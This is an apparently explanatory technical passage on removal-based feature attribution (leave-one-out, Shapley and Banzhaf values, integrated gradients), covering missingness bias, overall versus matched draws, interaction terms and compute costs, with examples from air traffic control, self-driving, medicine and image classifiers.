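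| What the car does | Error with pedestrian | Error without pedestrian | Error avoided by including the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 0.69 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Continues | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.59 |

The pedestrian's data look helpful if the car brakes and harmful if it continues, although the model made the same prediction in both cases. A single scene therefore can't show whether the data help. If cars in this situation actually brake half the time, the score averages about 0.5 over many scenes, which correctly shows that the data help.

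A third option is to measure how far the whole predicted distribution shifts. The total variation distance, for example, adds up the absolute changes in all the probabilities and halves the result. Here it is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4, whatever the car does. If the model predicts a path, researchers can measure the distance between the paths predicted with and without the input. Covert and colleagues list a related approach that calculates the error by treating the model's prediction for the full input as the truth, so it doesn't need the real outcome either.

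The distribution can matter even for a tool that displays a single number. Henderson and colleagues' scores use only the predicted median. Suppose that removing an aircraft leaves the median at five but lowers the 90th percentile from eleven to seven. The aircraft's score is zero, even though its presence makes the network predict a higher chance that the next ten minutes will be very busy. A supervisor deciding whether to call in another controller would want to know about that risk.

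### Signs and averages

An analyst who averages scores over many scenes can keep their signs or take absolute values first. Suppose aircraft on a certain route score +3 in half the scenes, because they get in other aircraft's way, and −3 in the other half, because the model associates them with a quiet traffic pattern. Their average score is zero, so they appear not to matter, even though their average absolute score is 3.

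When scores are averaged as absolute values, small random changes no longer cancel, so even an irrelevant entity gets an average above zero. The analyst therefore needs to know how large a score would arise by chance. It is best to report both the signed and absolute averages, because a signed average near zero with a large absolute average indicates that effects in opposite directions are cancelling. In that case, the analyst should look at the individual scenes.

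Averaging across outputs can also change which input appears to matter most. Sadric and colleagues tested this with a network trained to predict the active power at each node of a grid, which follows a known formula. Voltage angle was the most important input at one node, as the formula implies, but reactive power ranked first when importance was averaged across all nodes. Reactive power isn't in the formula, but it correlates with active power, and the network had learned to use that correlation.

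### Neighbours in trajectory prediction

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) used removal to check a popular claim about trajectory predictors, which predict where a pedestrian, vehicle or player will go next from its own past path and those of its neighbours. Developers attributed part of these models' accuracy to learning how people and vehicles respond to each other. To find out which information made the predictions accurate, Makansi and colleagues scored each neighbour by how much including it reduced the error.

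To remove a neighbour, they cut the edge joining it to the target, the person or vehicle whose path the model was predicting. They then calculated each neighbour's Shapley value. To summarise a dataset, they averaged the highest neighbour score from each scene, reasoning that only a few neighbours usually influence the target. If one neighbour out of ten scores 2 and the others score zero, the mean is only 0.2, but the maximum is 2.

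They also measured the error with all neighbours removed. The table shows this error for Trajectron++, a leading model, and for their own variant of it, which handles each neighbour separately instead of pooling neighbours of the same type. The error is the average distance between the true path and the closest predicted path. Figures are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Trajectron++, with → without neighbours | Variant, with → without neighbours |
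|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY (pedestrians) | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| Stanford Drone Dataset (campus traffic) | 1.35 → 1.35 | 1.39 → 1.39 |
| nuScenes (city driving) | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.26 → 0.26 |
| SportVU (basketball) | 4.86 → 6.62 | 4.78 → 7.49 |

On the first three datasets, all standard benchmarks, the models did just as well without neighbours. The highest neighbour scores were close to zero, and a random agent added to the scene scored about the same as the real neighbours. On the basketball data, real neighbours scored clearly higher than random ones. During one counterattack, three other players and the ball contributed to the prediction, while the target's own past path had relatively little influence. Makansi and colleagues concluded that the models could learn interactions but did not use them on the standard datasets, which were therefore a poor test of that ability.

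The basketball result is convincing, but the near-zero results have another possible explanation. Taking the maximum discards negative scores. If one neighbour scores zero and another makes the prediction much worse, the maximum is zero, as if the model had ignored both. The errors in the table don't show which explanation is right, because they are averages in which the effects of helpful and harmful neighbours could cancel. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) found that these effects nearly cancel in more recent models. Developers need to know which is happening, because a model that ignores pedestrians has a different fault from one that responds to the wrong pedestrians.

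Makansi and colleagues also point out that a neighbour with a score near zero may still have influenced the target in real life, because the model may have failed to learn that influence. But if experts already know that the neighbour mattered, such a score is evidence of a fault in the model.

### Dividing a prediction among nodes, edges and the whole system

Some predictions depend on conditions that don't belong to any single entity. Sadric and Schäfer (2026), in *Toward Explainable GNN-Based Dynamic Stability Assessment via Joint Feature Attribution*, propose a way to include them. Their model predicts how the loss of a particular transmission line would affect a power grid's stability. Its inputs are the power and voltage at each bus (a node where lines meet), the electrical properties of each line, and figures for the grid as a whole, such as an imbalance in power. They divide the prediction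 as follows:

prediction − baseline prediction = buses at the ends of the failed line + the failed line + surrounding network + system-wide conditions.

The baseline is the prediction for a reference state, here the grid before the failure. An operator could then tell whether a warning comes from one weak line or from a shortage across the grid, which call for different responses.

Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together in small steps from their reference values to their actual values, without removing any. At each step it calculates how much each input contributes to the change in output, then adds up each input's contributions to get its score. The scores sum exactly to the total change in output, a property called completeness that leave-one-out scores generally lack. For example, suppose a prediction is the product of one bus value and one line value, which rise from zero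 to 2 and 3, so the output rises from zero to 6. Resetting either value to zero reduces the output to zero, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 6, and the scores sum to 12. Integrated gradients gives each value a score of 3, for a total of 6.

Completeness doesn't show that the scores are divided correctly among the inputs. Sadric and Schäfer prove that the scores add up, but they have not yet tested whether the highest-scoring inputs are the ones that physically matter, which they suggest doing with dynamic re-simulation. The choice of baseline can also hide an influence, because any input that has the same value in both states scores zero. For instance, the resistance of a neighbouring line may be the same before and after the failure, and would then score zero however heavily the model relies on it. Deleting that line from the graph and running the model again could reveal the dependence.

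## Making an input absent without misleading the model

A graph network accepts a scene with any number of aircraft, so Henderson and colleagues could delete one. Most models need a value for every input. A hospital model trained on ten columns of patient data can't make a prediction from nine. Convolutional networks, the type of image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus studied, slide small filters across the whole picture and can't process one with a hole in it. To remove an input from such a model, the analyst has to replace it with something else, and the scores depend on the replacement.

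### Four ways to define absence

Let *S* be the set of entities that stay and *R* the set that the analyst removes. Write *x*(*S*) for the actual data of the entities that stay, *b*(*R*) for preset values, *X*(*R*) for randomly drawn values, and E for the average over many draws. There are four main ways to calculate the subset value:

| Method | *v*(*S*) | What replaces the missing data |
|---|---|---|
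| Fixed baseline | *f*(*x*(*S*), *b*(*R*)) | Preset values, such as zero or the average |
| Overall draws ("marginal") | E[*f*(*x*(*S*), *X*(*R*))] | Values from randomly chosen cases |
| Matched draws ("conditional") | E[*f*(*x*(*S*), *X*(*R*)) given *x*(*S*)] | Values from cases that match the remaining data |
| True deletion | *f*(*x*(*S*)) | Nothing |

Suppose the analyst removes the blood pressure of an 80-year-old patient. A fixed baseline might replace it with the average for all patients. With overall draws, the analyst runs the model many times with blood pressures from random patients of all ages and averages the predictions. With matched draws, the blood pressures come from patients of about 80 whose other results are also similar. True deletion works only in models that take sets, graphs or sequences of varying length.

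A fixed baseline needs only one run of the model, but few values are neutral. A blood pressure of zero describes a dead patient, and blacking out part of a brain scan changes nothing if that part is already black. Drawing replacement values from all patients avoids choosing a single value but can produce odd combinations, especially when each missing value comes from a different person, as in one method that Covert and colleagues list. The model may then receive an adult's height with a baby's weight. Drawing only from patients who match on the remaining inputs avoids such combinations, but few patients will match on nine other columns, so the analyst has to estimate the distribution. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes the procedures for this as more complex and error-prone.

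Some popular methods don't fully remove an input, because the value that replaces it still depends on the original. One example is LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on many altered copies of a data point. Its version for tables replaces a category with a different one, so "removing" a yes always turns it into a no.

Blurring part of an image has a similar fault. Covert and colleagues note that large, smooth objects such as mountains remain after blurring. A more ambitious method uses a generative model to fill the gap with a plausible background. One study of road scenes, described below, erased objects this way. The method approximates matched draws, but the generator may add something new that affects the prediction.

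### Overall or matched draws

SHAP's designers justified their method with matched draws, but their software used overall draws as an easier approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argued that these attempts were mistaken and that overall draws were correct in the first place.

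One argument starts from the difference between a patient's real age and the number in the age field. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can change the number without changing the patient or the other fields. Because the model's output depends only on the fields, the analyst should measure the effect of some fields by holding them fixed and letting the others vary as they usually do, without adjusting them to match the fixed values. This requires no knowledge of what causes what in the real world.

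For example, suppose a hospital records the same test result twice, once on the ward and once in the laboratory, and the two entries always agree. Half the patients test positive. A model returns 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one, and it reads only the ward's entry. A patient who tests positive gets these scores:

| | Overall draws | Matched draws |
|---|---|---|
| Ward entry, leave-one-out score | 0.5 | 0 |
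| Laboratory entry, leave-one-out score | 0 | 0 |
| Ward entry, Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Laboratory entry, Shapley value | 0 | 0.25 |

The methods differ only when the laboratory's entry is present and the ward's is missing. Overall draws fill the gap with a positive result half the time, so the subset value is 0.5. Matched draws always fill it with a positive result, because the laboratory's entry is positive, so the subset value is 1. (With neither entry it is 0.5, and with the ward's entry or both it is 1, whichever method the analyst uses.)

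Janzing and colleagues give a mathematically identical example and object to the Shapley value of 0.25 for an entry the model never uses. The leave-one-out scores are even worse for someone validating the model, because matched draws give a score of zero to the only entry the model uses.

The usual objection to overall draws is that they test the model on impossible cases, such as a patient with a positive ward entry and a negative laboratory entry. This is harmless here because the model ignores the laboratory entry, but a model that reads both might respond unpredictably to the contradiction. Covert and colleagues also argue that only matched draws are consistent with the standard axioms of probability. If a model outputs the correct probability of a disease given all the data, averaging its output over matched draws gives the correct probability given the remaining data, while using overall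 draws generally does not.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that both methods are valid for different purposes. In one experiment, the researchers used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to use only one gene from each group of correlated genes. Ranking genes by matched draws recovered more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes that the model did not use. A biologist looking for genes to study would prefer this ranking, since the model is only a means of learning about the disease.

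In their other main experiment, they ranked each loan applicant's data by Shapley value, reset up to ten items to the average in that order, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further when the scores were based on overall draws. This result was almost inevitable because, in the type of model they used, such a score is the item's weight times its difference from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction (in log odds) changes when the item is reset. The experiment illustrates what overall draws measure but can't show that applicants should prefer them.

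Critics also say that overall draws ignore too much of the world outside the model. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that they detach the model from the setting where people use it, making the model's effect on real populations harder to assess. *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19* (2022) reports the criticism that they measure only direct effects and miss root causes. If smoking raises blood pressure and a model reads only blood pressure, smoking scores zero. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method, which uses known causal links to let blood pressure change when the analyst changes smoking. Like re-simulation, it needs assumptions about how the rest of the case would respond. Researchers have not settled the matter, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls a source of controversy.

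Overall draws are usually the better choice for validation, which aims to find out what the model uses. Matched draws can help check whether a model's predictions track a variable that is not one of its inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index, and matched draws still gave the index some credit because it correlates with inputs such as waist size. Matched draws could similarly reveal that a lender's model tracks race through other data when race is not an input.

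### Inputs unlike the training data

An off-distribution input is unlike anything in the model's training data, and training does little to determine the model's output for it. In any removal test, a model's output may change because of the alteration itself rather than the loss of information.

Lin and colleagues show how much room this leaves. Take two models that give identical outputs on all realistic inputs. Let *q* be the probability that an altered input is realistic, and *B* the largest absolute value that either model can output. The two models' subset values can then differ by up to

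2*B*(1 − *q*).

Two tools that would behave identically in service could get different removal scores if some altered inputs are unrealistic. The scores must be equal if every altered input is realistic, but if none is, the formula allows them to differ by as much as the range of outputs permits.

A dishonest developer can exploit this gap. A lender's model could use race on genuine applications but switch to a rule that ignores race when it receives the strange records that LIME or SHAP generates. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that built such models, and further work that used matched draws to expose the hidden input.

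### Missingness bias in images

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the problem in image classifiers. They removed 16-by-16-pixel squares from 10,000 pictures in the standard ImageNet collection, in random order or starting with the most or least important. They compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides a picture into patches and processes each as a separate item, called a token.

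When Jain and colleagues blacked out squares of an image, ResNet-50 began to predict crossword puzzles, mazes and cartons. With a quarter of the image gone, its predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained. They changed quickly even when the least important squares were removed first, so the loss of important content can't fully explain the change. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

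Filling the missing regions with a colour also made explanations unreliable. LIME was run on the same pictures with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the lists of regions it ranked highest under different colours agreed hardly more than random lists would. An analyst who used only black could not have seen that the rankings depended on the colour.

The size of the squares matters too. Jain and colleagues also tried squares of 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels, which divide a picture into 256 pieces at the smallest size and 16 at the largest. The bias appeared at every size but was weaker for very large squares, perhaps because many small black squares look more like a crossword grid. However, large squares make the result less precise, because one might cover both a dog's face and the ball beside it, and the score can't show which mattered. With very small squares, the dog may remain recognisable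 whichever one is missing, so every square scores close to zero. An analyst should therefore try several sizes before concluding that a region is unimportant.

A vision transformer can work without the black squares because its attention layers accept any number of tokens, and each token carries information about its position. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the missing squares and left the others unchanged. The transformer's prediction usually stayed the same even with large parts of the picture missing, and when it changed, the new prediction was still related to the picture. Some of this improvement came from the type of network, because blacking out squares also biased the transformer less than ResNet-50. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further.

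They also removed people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the classifiers still detected the same objects among those that remained. The transformer's answers changed less, but this is weaker evidence because some change may be correct. A blurry shape is more likely to be a tennis racket if someone is holding it, so a good classifier might lose confidence when the person is removed.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

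In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues used token dropping to find pictures that a model classifies correctly for the wrong reason. They dropped each of a picture's 196 tokens in turn and recorded the fall in the model's confidence in the correct class. They then divided the average fall for tokens outside the box drawn around the object by the average fall for tokens inside it. A ratio above one means the background matters more per token than the object.

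Kang and colleagues say that the altered picture "remains within the model's natural input space". That is plausible when only one token is missing, but a transformer trained only on complete pictures has never received 195 tokens. Even though it can process the shorter list, it may not respond sensibly.

XGBoost, one of the tree methods in the air traffic comparison, accepts records with blanks. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) nonetheless found that leaving values blank produced more bias than filling in the average on two medical datasets. One possible reason is that each branch of a tree has a default direction for blanks, and if the training data had no blanks at that branch, the data did not determine the direction.

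To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compared how often a model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with randomly removed parts. If these shares are *p*(*c*) and *p*′(*c*) for class *c*, the bias is

Σ *p*′(*c*) ln[*p*′(*c*)/*p*(*c*)],

summed over the classes. It is zero if the shares are the same. A model that calls half of all intact scans healthy, but 80% of altered ones, has a bias of about 0.19. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly reported a brain tumour but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible.

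MCal takes little compute and corrects for the bias from altering inputs without changing the model. It applies a linear correction to the model's raw outputs, fitted so that predictions on altered inputs agree with the original predictions on intact ones. Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, though retraining worked better on the brain scans.

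The measure and the remedy both have a drawback for attribution. Random removal will sometimes hide the tumour itself, which makes "healthy" a reasonable answer, but the measure counts the shift as bias. MCal also aims to keep predictions unchanged when inputs are removed. A correction that fully achieved this would give every input a score of zero. A linear correction can't do that, but it may still shrink scores that reflect a real dependence, so an analyst who uses it should also report the uncorrected scores.

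Sridhar and colleagues also note that the bias correlates strongly with the share of the input that is missing. This favours leave-one-out scores, which need only one removal at a time. Shapley values also need runs on nearly empty inputs, where the bias is likely to be greatest.

### Why deletion can mislead a graph model

Deleting an aircraft from a graph changes how the network processes the remaining aircraft, even though it leaves no artificial placeholder like the black square used to mask part of an image. Suppose a network averages the information from aircraft B's two neighbours, a distant aircraft that contributes 0 and a nearby one that contributes 6. Deleting the distant aircraft raises the average from 3 to 6, so the network may predict more clearances for B. The distant aircraft then gets a negative score, as if its presence made B easier to handle. This score is faithful to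 the network, which predicts fewer clearances when harmless aircraft dilute the average. But an analyst could easily misread it as evidence that the network has learned something about the distant aircraft. Attention layers can produce the same effect because the remaining neighbours' weights increase when one neighbour is removed.

Other networks scale each message by the degrees (numbers of connections) of the two nodes, commonly dividing it by the square root of the product of the degrees. If B and D each have four connections, the network divides the message between them by 4. Deleting an aircraft connected to both leaves each with three connections. The network then divides by 3, so the message grows by a third although nothing about B or D themselves has changed.

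Removing an input may also leave a scene that never occurs in practice. Suppose three cars have stopped for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the analyst deletes the pedestrian. The model now receives three stationary cars with no visible reason to have stopped. It may still predict that they will stay there, because stationary cars in the training data usually had a reason to wait. The prediction would then barely change, and the pedestrian would score close to zero even if pedestrians normally have a large effect on the model's predictions. The same problem arises in air traffic when an aircraft is held at an unusual level to avoid another one and the analyst deletes the other aircraft.

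### Weighing the remedies

A developer can train a model on inputs with random parts missing, so that it learns to handle gaps. Jain and colleagues did this with half the squares removed. Afterwards, ResNet-50's predictions changed much less often when they blacked out squares, and LIME's explanations of it became clearly better than random ones. The transformer, which had little bias to begin with, behaved almost the same as before.

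This training changes what a removal score means. In the hospital example, the model would learn to use the laboratory's entry whenever the ward's was blank. Both entries would then have a leave-one-out score of zero, which is correct for the new model, since it can make the same prediction with either one missing.

Air traffic adds a further difficulty, because removing an aircraft can change the correct label. A picture of a dog with part of it missing still shows a dog, so the developer can keep the label. But when a developer deletes an aircraft from a past scene, nobody knows how many clearances the controller would have issued without it. If the developer kept the original count, the network would learn to allow for aircraft it can't see, whereas the analyst wants a prediction for a sector that does not contain them.

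Another remedy is to remove the input and retrain. Jain and colleagues discuss RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which trains new copies of a model on images with pixels blacked out, so that the altered images resemble its training data. They point out that conclusions about the retrained model may not hold for the original. Li and colleagues' word vectors were an example. Retraining is therefore more useful for deciding whether the next version needs an input than for validating the current one. Training with random removals has the same limitation unless the developer validates and deploys the model trained this way.

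Analysts can also make a small, realistic change to an input instead of removing it. In the invented three-aircraft scene, A climbs through the levels that B has to descend through. The analyst can give A a lower exit level, so that it stays below B. Each aircraft still needs one routine clearance, so a good model's prediction should fall from five to three. The difference of two is the work that the conflict causes. Deleting A would lower the prediction by three, because A's own clearance would disappear too.

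The analyst can also lower A's exit level in steps and watch how the prediction changes. The prediction should stop falling once A is safely clear of B. If it keeps falling, the model is probably responding to the exit level itself. To do this with Henderson and colleagues' network, the analyst would have to update A's cleared level as well as its exit level, and any edges that depend on them.

These changes keep the number of aircraft the same and are less likely to produce an impossible scene. But they measure the effect of where A is going, which is narrower than the effect of its presence. The result also depends on the chosen level, because moving A away from B may put A in the way of another aircraft. An analyst should therefore try several levels, and use deletion to measure how much the prediction depends on A being there at all.

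### Checking for the problem

An analyst can compare two ways of removing the same entity, as Jain and colleagues did with colours. For example, the analyst could delete an aircraft, or move it to a distant part of the sector where it needs no instructions and doesn't affect any others. If the two methods give very different scores, at least one score reflects the method of removal, and the analyst shouldn't rely on either until the cause is clear. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because both methods may mislead the model in the same way. The two methods must also be meant to measure the same thing. Overall and matched draws should disagree when inputs are correlated, as they did in the hospital example, so a difference between them isn't evidence of a fault.

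The analyst can also compare the thinned scenes with the training data. A simple check is whether the two have similar numbers of aircraft, neighbours per aircraft, and mixes of climbs and descents. This would miss the cars at the empty crossing, since stationary cars and empty crossings are both common. A stricter check trains a second model to distinguish thinned scenes from real ones, using all the data that the tool under test receives. If the second model is right only about half the time on an equal mix of the two, it has found no difference, but if it is right 95% of the time, the thinned scenes are recognisably artificial and the tool may be responding to that. The analyst can then take the scenes that were easiest to recognise and rescore the entities removed from them, using a smaller, more realistic change.

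## Handling inputs that duplicate or depend on each other

A self-driving car's planning software has stopped the car for two pedestrians standing side by side in front of it. If an analyst deletes either pedestrian from the input and runs the planner again, the car stays stopped because the other pedestrian still blocks the way. Both leave-one-out scores are therefore zero, although the car is waiting only because of the pedestrians. The two inputs are redundant, meaning that either alone is enough to produce the output.

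*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used this example to criticise a method for ranking road users from *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (Refaat, Ding and colleagues, 2019). Refaat and colleagues wanted a self-driving car to spend its limited computing power on the road users most likely to affect its plans. To get training data, they ran a planner in simulation and recorded how much each road user changed the plan. Their own planner kept track of this, but for planners that don't, they suggested comparing plans made with and without each road user.

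The criticism applies to leave-one-out scores but not to the formula that Refaat and colleagues give, which compares a plan that ignores everyone with a plan that considers only one road user. Either pedestrian alone would stop the car, so each gets full credit. This add-one-in score fails when inputs have an effect only together, as when two broken-down lorries block both lanes of a road. If only one lorry were there, the car would change lanes, so each gets a low add-one-in score. Removing either lorry from the real scene lets the car drive on, so each gets a high leave-one-out score.

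The method they used in their experiments can have a third problem. Their planner adjusts its plan step by step until it satisfies a constraint for every road user, and each road user's score is the size of the adjustment their constraint causes. If the planner deals with the left pedestrian first, the car has already stopped by the time it gets to the right one, who may then receive no credit. In the other order, the left pedestrian would receive none. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), which analyses decisions involving several agents, also concludes, more generally, that an agent's importance depends on which others the decision-maker has already taken into account. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all possible orders, so each pedestrian gets half the credit.

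### Splitting a prediction into joint terms

The differences between these scores become clear if one splits the model's output into terms. Write *m*(*T*) for the part of the output that appears only when all the entities in the set *T* are present, and that no smaller group of them produces. With ∅ for the empty scene, the terms for single entities and pairs are

*m*(*i*) = *v*(*i*) − *v*(∅)

*m*(*i*, *j*) = *v*(*i*, *j*) − *v*(*i*) − *v*(*j*) + *v*(∅).

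A pair term is the interaction between two entities in an otherwise empty scene. For a larger set, *m*(*T*) is what remains of *v*(*T*) after subtracting the terms of all its smaller subsets, including *m*(∅) = *v*(∅). It follows that the output for any set *S* is the sum of the terms inside it:

*v*(*S*) = Σ *m*(*T*), over all *T* contained in *S*.

Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses them to compare a wide range of explanation methods.

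Removing entity *i* from the full scene eliminates every term whose set contains *i* and leaves the others unchanged. So

leave-one-out(*i*) = Σ *m*(*T*), over all *T* containing *i*.

For the Shapley value, imagine that the entities join the scene one at a time in random order. The term *m*(*T*) appears when the last member of *T* arrives, and that member gets the credit. Every member is equally likely to be last, so on average they share the term equally:

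Shapley(*i*) = Σ *m*(*T*)/|*T*|, over all *T* containing *i*,

where |*T*| is the number of entities in *T*.

Adding up the Shapley values of all the entities counts each term once, so the sum is exactly *v* of the full scene minus *v*(∅). Adding up the leave-one-out scores counts each term once for every member. Pair terms count twice and triple terms three times, which makes the sum differ from the true total by

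Σ (|*T*| − 1) *m*(*T*), over all non-empty *T*.

This is why the summed workload scores in Henderson and colleagues' study can count a conflict more than once.

### Conflicting aircraft and duplicate warnings

In the invented three-aircraft scene, the routine clearances give *m*(A) = *m*(B) = *m*(C) = 1, the conflict gives *m*(A, B) = 2, and all the other terms are zero.

As an example of redundancy, suppose a hospital tool gives an alert (output 1) if either of two test results is abnormal, and both are abnormal in a patient. Each result has a term of 1, and the pair has a term of −1 because the two together still produce only one alert.

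| Entity | Add-one-in | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 1 | 1 + 2/2 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Aircraft B | 1 | 1 + 2/2 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Aircraft C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum (true total 5) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Test result 1 | 1 | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Test result 2 | 1 | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Sum (true total 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A positive pair term means that two entities have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one usually means that they partly duplicate each other. An entity's leave-one-out score includes the full value of its pair terms, both positive and negative. The score is therefore high for aircraft in conflict, and it can be zero for a test result that would have triggered the alert on its own.

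The choice of score can change the sign of an input's attribution. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a film-review model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" made the predicted verdict less favourable on its own, although its Shapley value and leave-one-out score were both positive. The pairs "bad" with "but" and "but" with "enjoyable" had strong positive interactions, which makes sense because "but" shows that the bad acting isn't the reviewer's final judgement.

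Neither Shapley values nor leave-one-out scores can show on their own whether the model has detected a conflict between two inputs. An analyst who wants to know this should report the pair term itself.

### Banzhaf values

The Banzhaf value averages an entity's effect over all subsets of the other entities, giving every subset the same weight. The Shapley value instead gives every subset *size* the same weight. In terms of *m*,

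Banzhaf(*i*) = Σ *m*(*T*)/2^(|*T*| − 1), over all *T* containing *i*.

The Banzhaf value gives each entity half of a pair term, as the Shapley value does, so the two agree in both examples above. But it gives each entity a quarter of a triple term, while the Shapley value gives a third. Suppose there are three pedestrians in front of the car, and any one of them is enough to make it stop. The single terms are 1, the pair terms are −1 and the triple term is 1. Each pedestrian has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The Banzhaf values add up to 3/4 instead of 1, so they can't serve as shares of the total.

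A polynomial in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which concerns faster ways to calculate Shapley values on graphs, connects all four scores:

*g*(*t*) = Σ *m*(*T*) *t*^(|*T*| − 1), over all *T* containing *i*.

We can read *t* as the probability that each of the other entities is present. At *t* = 0, none of the others is present, and *g* is the add-one-in score. At *t* = 1, all of them are present, and *g* is the leave-one-out score. The Banzhaf value is *g*(1/2), and the Shapley value is the average of *g* over all *t* from 0 to 1. For aircraft A, *g*(*t*) = 1 + 2*t*, which rises from 1 to 3 as the others become more likely to be present. For one of the three pedestrians, *g*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)², which falls from 1 to 0 because the presence of either of the other two makes that pedestrian redundant.

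### The cost for fifteen entities

Some scores also take much longer to compute than others. The table is based on a scene with 15 entities and a model that takes a hundredth of a second per run.

| Method | Runs per scenario | Time for 1,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Single removals | 16 | 3 minutes |
| Single removals and pairs | 121 | 20 minutes |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | about 1,400 | 4 hours |
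| All subsets | 32,768 | 4 days |

Running every subset gives exact values for all the scores. Each additional entity doubles the work, so this soon becomes impractical.

Sampling random orders avoids the doubling. For each order, the analyst adds the entities one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. An entity's average change over many orders is an estimate of its Shapley value. With 15 entities, each order takes 14 runs, and all the orders share two more, one for the empty scene and one for the full scene. The standard error of the estimate is *s*/√*M*, where *M* is the number of orders and *s* is the standard deviation of the entity's effect from one order to the next. If *s* is one clearance, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.1, so a difference of 0.05 between two aircraft's estimates is too small to justify ranking one above the other. Halving the standard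 error takes 400 orders, or about 5,600 runs.

Removing singles and pairs is often the best compromise. If there are no terms for three or more entities, these 121 runs give the exact Shapley values:

Shapley(*i*) = leave-one-out(*i*) − ½ Σ interaction(*i*, *j*), over all other entities *j*,

where the analyst measures each interaction with everyone else present. Aircraft A gets 3 − 2/2 = 2, and each test result gets 0 + 1/2 = 0.5, as in the table above. None of these runs has more than two entities missing, so the scenes stay close to the real one.

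The formula fails when interactions among three or more inputs matter. With three pedestrians in front of the car, removing one or two changes nothing, so every single-pedestrian score and every pair interaction is zero. The formula then gives each pedestrian a Shapley value of zero instead of 1/3. Running the model once more, on the empty scene, can expose the mistake, because the estimated values should add up to the difference between its outputs on the full and empty scenes. Here they add up to zero, but the difference is 1. The estimates can still be wrong when the totals match, because large positive and negative interactions that the formula leaves out can cancel.

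Analysts who design their own sampling scheme need to vary the number of entities they leave in the scene. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) shows why for AI agents that look up stored memories before answering a question. If an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, its records can't determine the Shapley value of any of them, however long the records run. In a small example, an agent with four memories retrieves each possible pair once. The six results don't determine the four values, because raising every memory's value by 1 and lowering the baseline by 2 leaves all six predicted results unchanged.

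Behnam also proves that recovering every term up to pairs requires at least three different set sizes. With 15 entities, the full scene plus single and pair removals meets this requirement, since the scenes contain 15, 14 and 13 entities. Standard fitting software gives no warning when the runs are inadequate, because it returns a number for every item whether or not the data determine it.

### Removing groups

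An analyst can measure the combined effect of the two pedestrians by removing both at once, which takes only one extra run. The same method works for the two smoking columns in a medical record. A group's score is the sum of all the terms of *m* that involve at least one of its members.

Deciding which groups to remove is difficult because fifteen entities form 105 pairs and 455 triples, most of which are of no interest. Knowledge of the field can narrow these down to, for example, aircraft on the same route, tests that measure the same organ, or pedestrians standing close together. The analyst can also remove everything that ought to be irrelevant, as Roelofs and colleagues did with road users whom human labellers had judged to have no influence on the car. Fifty parked cars might each score zero when removed individually, even though removing all fifty changes the model's prediction.

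Some inputs never occur separately. A blood pressure measurement produces an upper and a lower figure, and if the nurse didn't take it, both are missing. Behnam recommends merging items that are always present or absent together and giving them one score, because records of past cases can't show how much each item contributes. An analyst who runs the model can score the two figures separately by deleting one of them, but the hospital would never produce a record with only one figure.

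### Searching for a few important interactions

A patient's notes may contain hundreds of words or sentences, so even testing every pair takes a lot of computation. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a language model's output usually depends on only a few interactions among its inputs. In one example, a film review contains the words "never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single score treat "never" and "fails" as if each made the review favourable on its own, although the favourable meaning comes from the combination.

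SPEX hides many words at once in each run, using an error-correcting code to choose which ones. Each important interaction between words changes the outputs in a distinctive pattern across the runs, and a decoder uses that pattern to identify the words involved. For 100 words, SPEX takes about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five words, out of about 79 million possible sets of that size or smaller.

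Kang, Butler and colleagues don't estimate the terms *m*(*T*) directly, because the calculation amplifies noise. A five-way term combines 32 outputs. If each output has an independent random error of the same size, the term's error is √32, or about 5.7, times as large. A pair interaction combines four outputs, so its error is twice that of a single output. An interaction of half a clearance is therefore less reliable than a single removal score of the same size.

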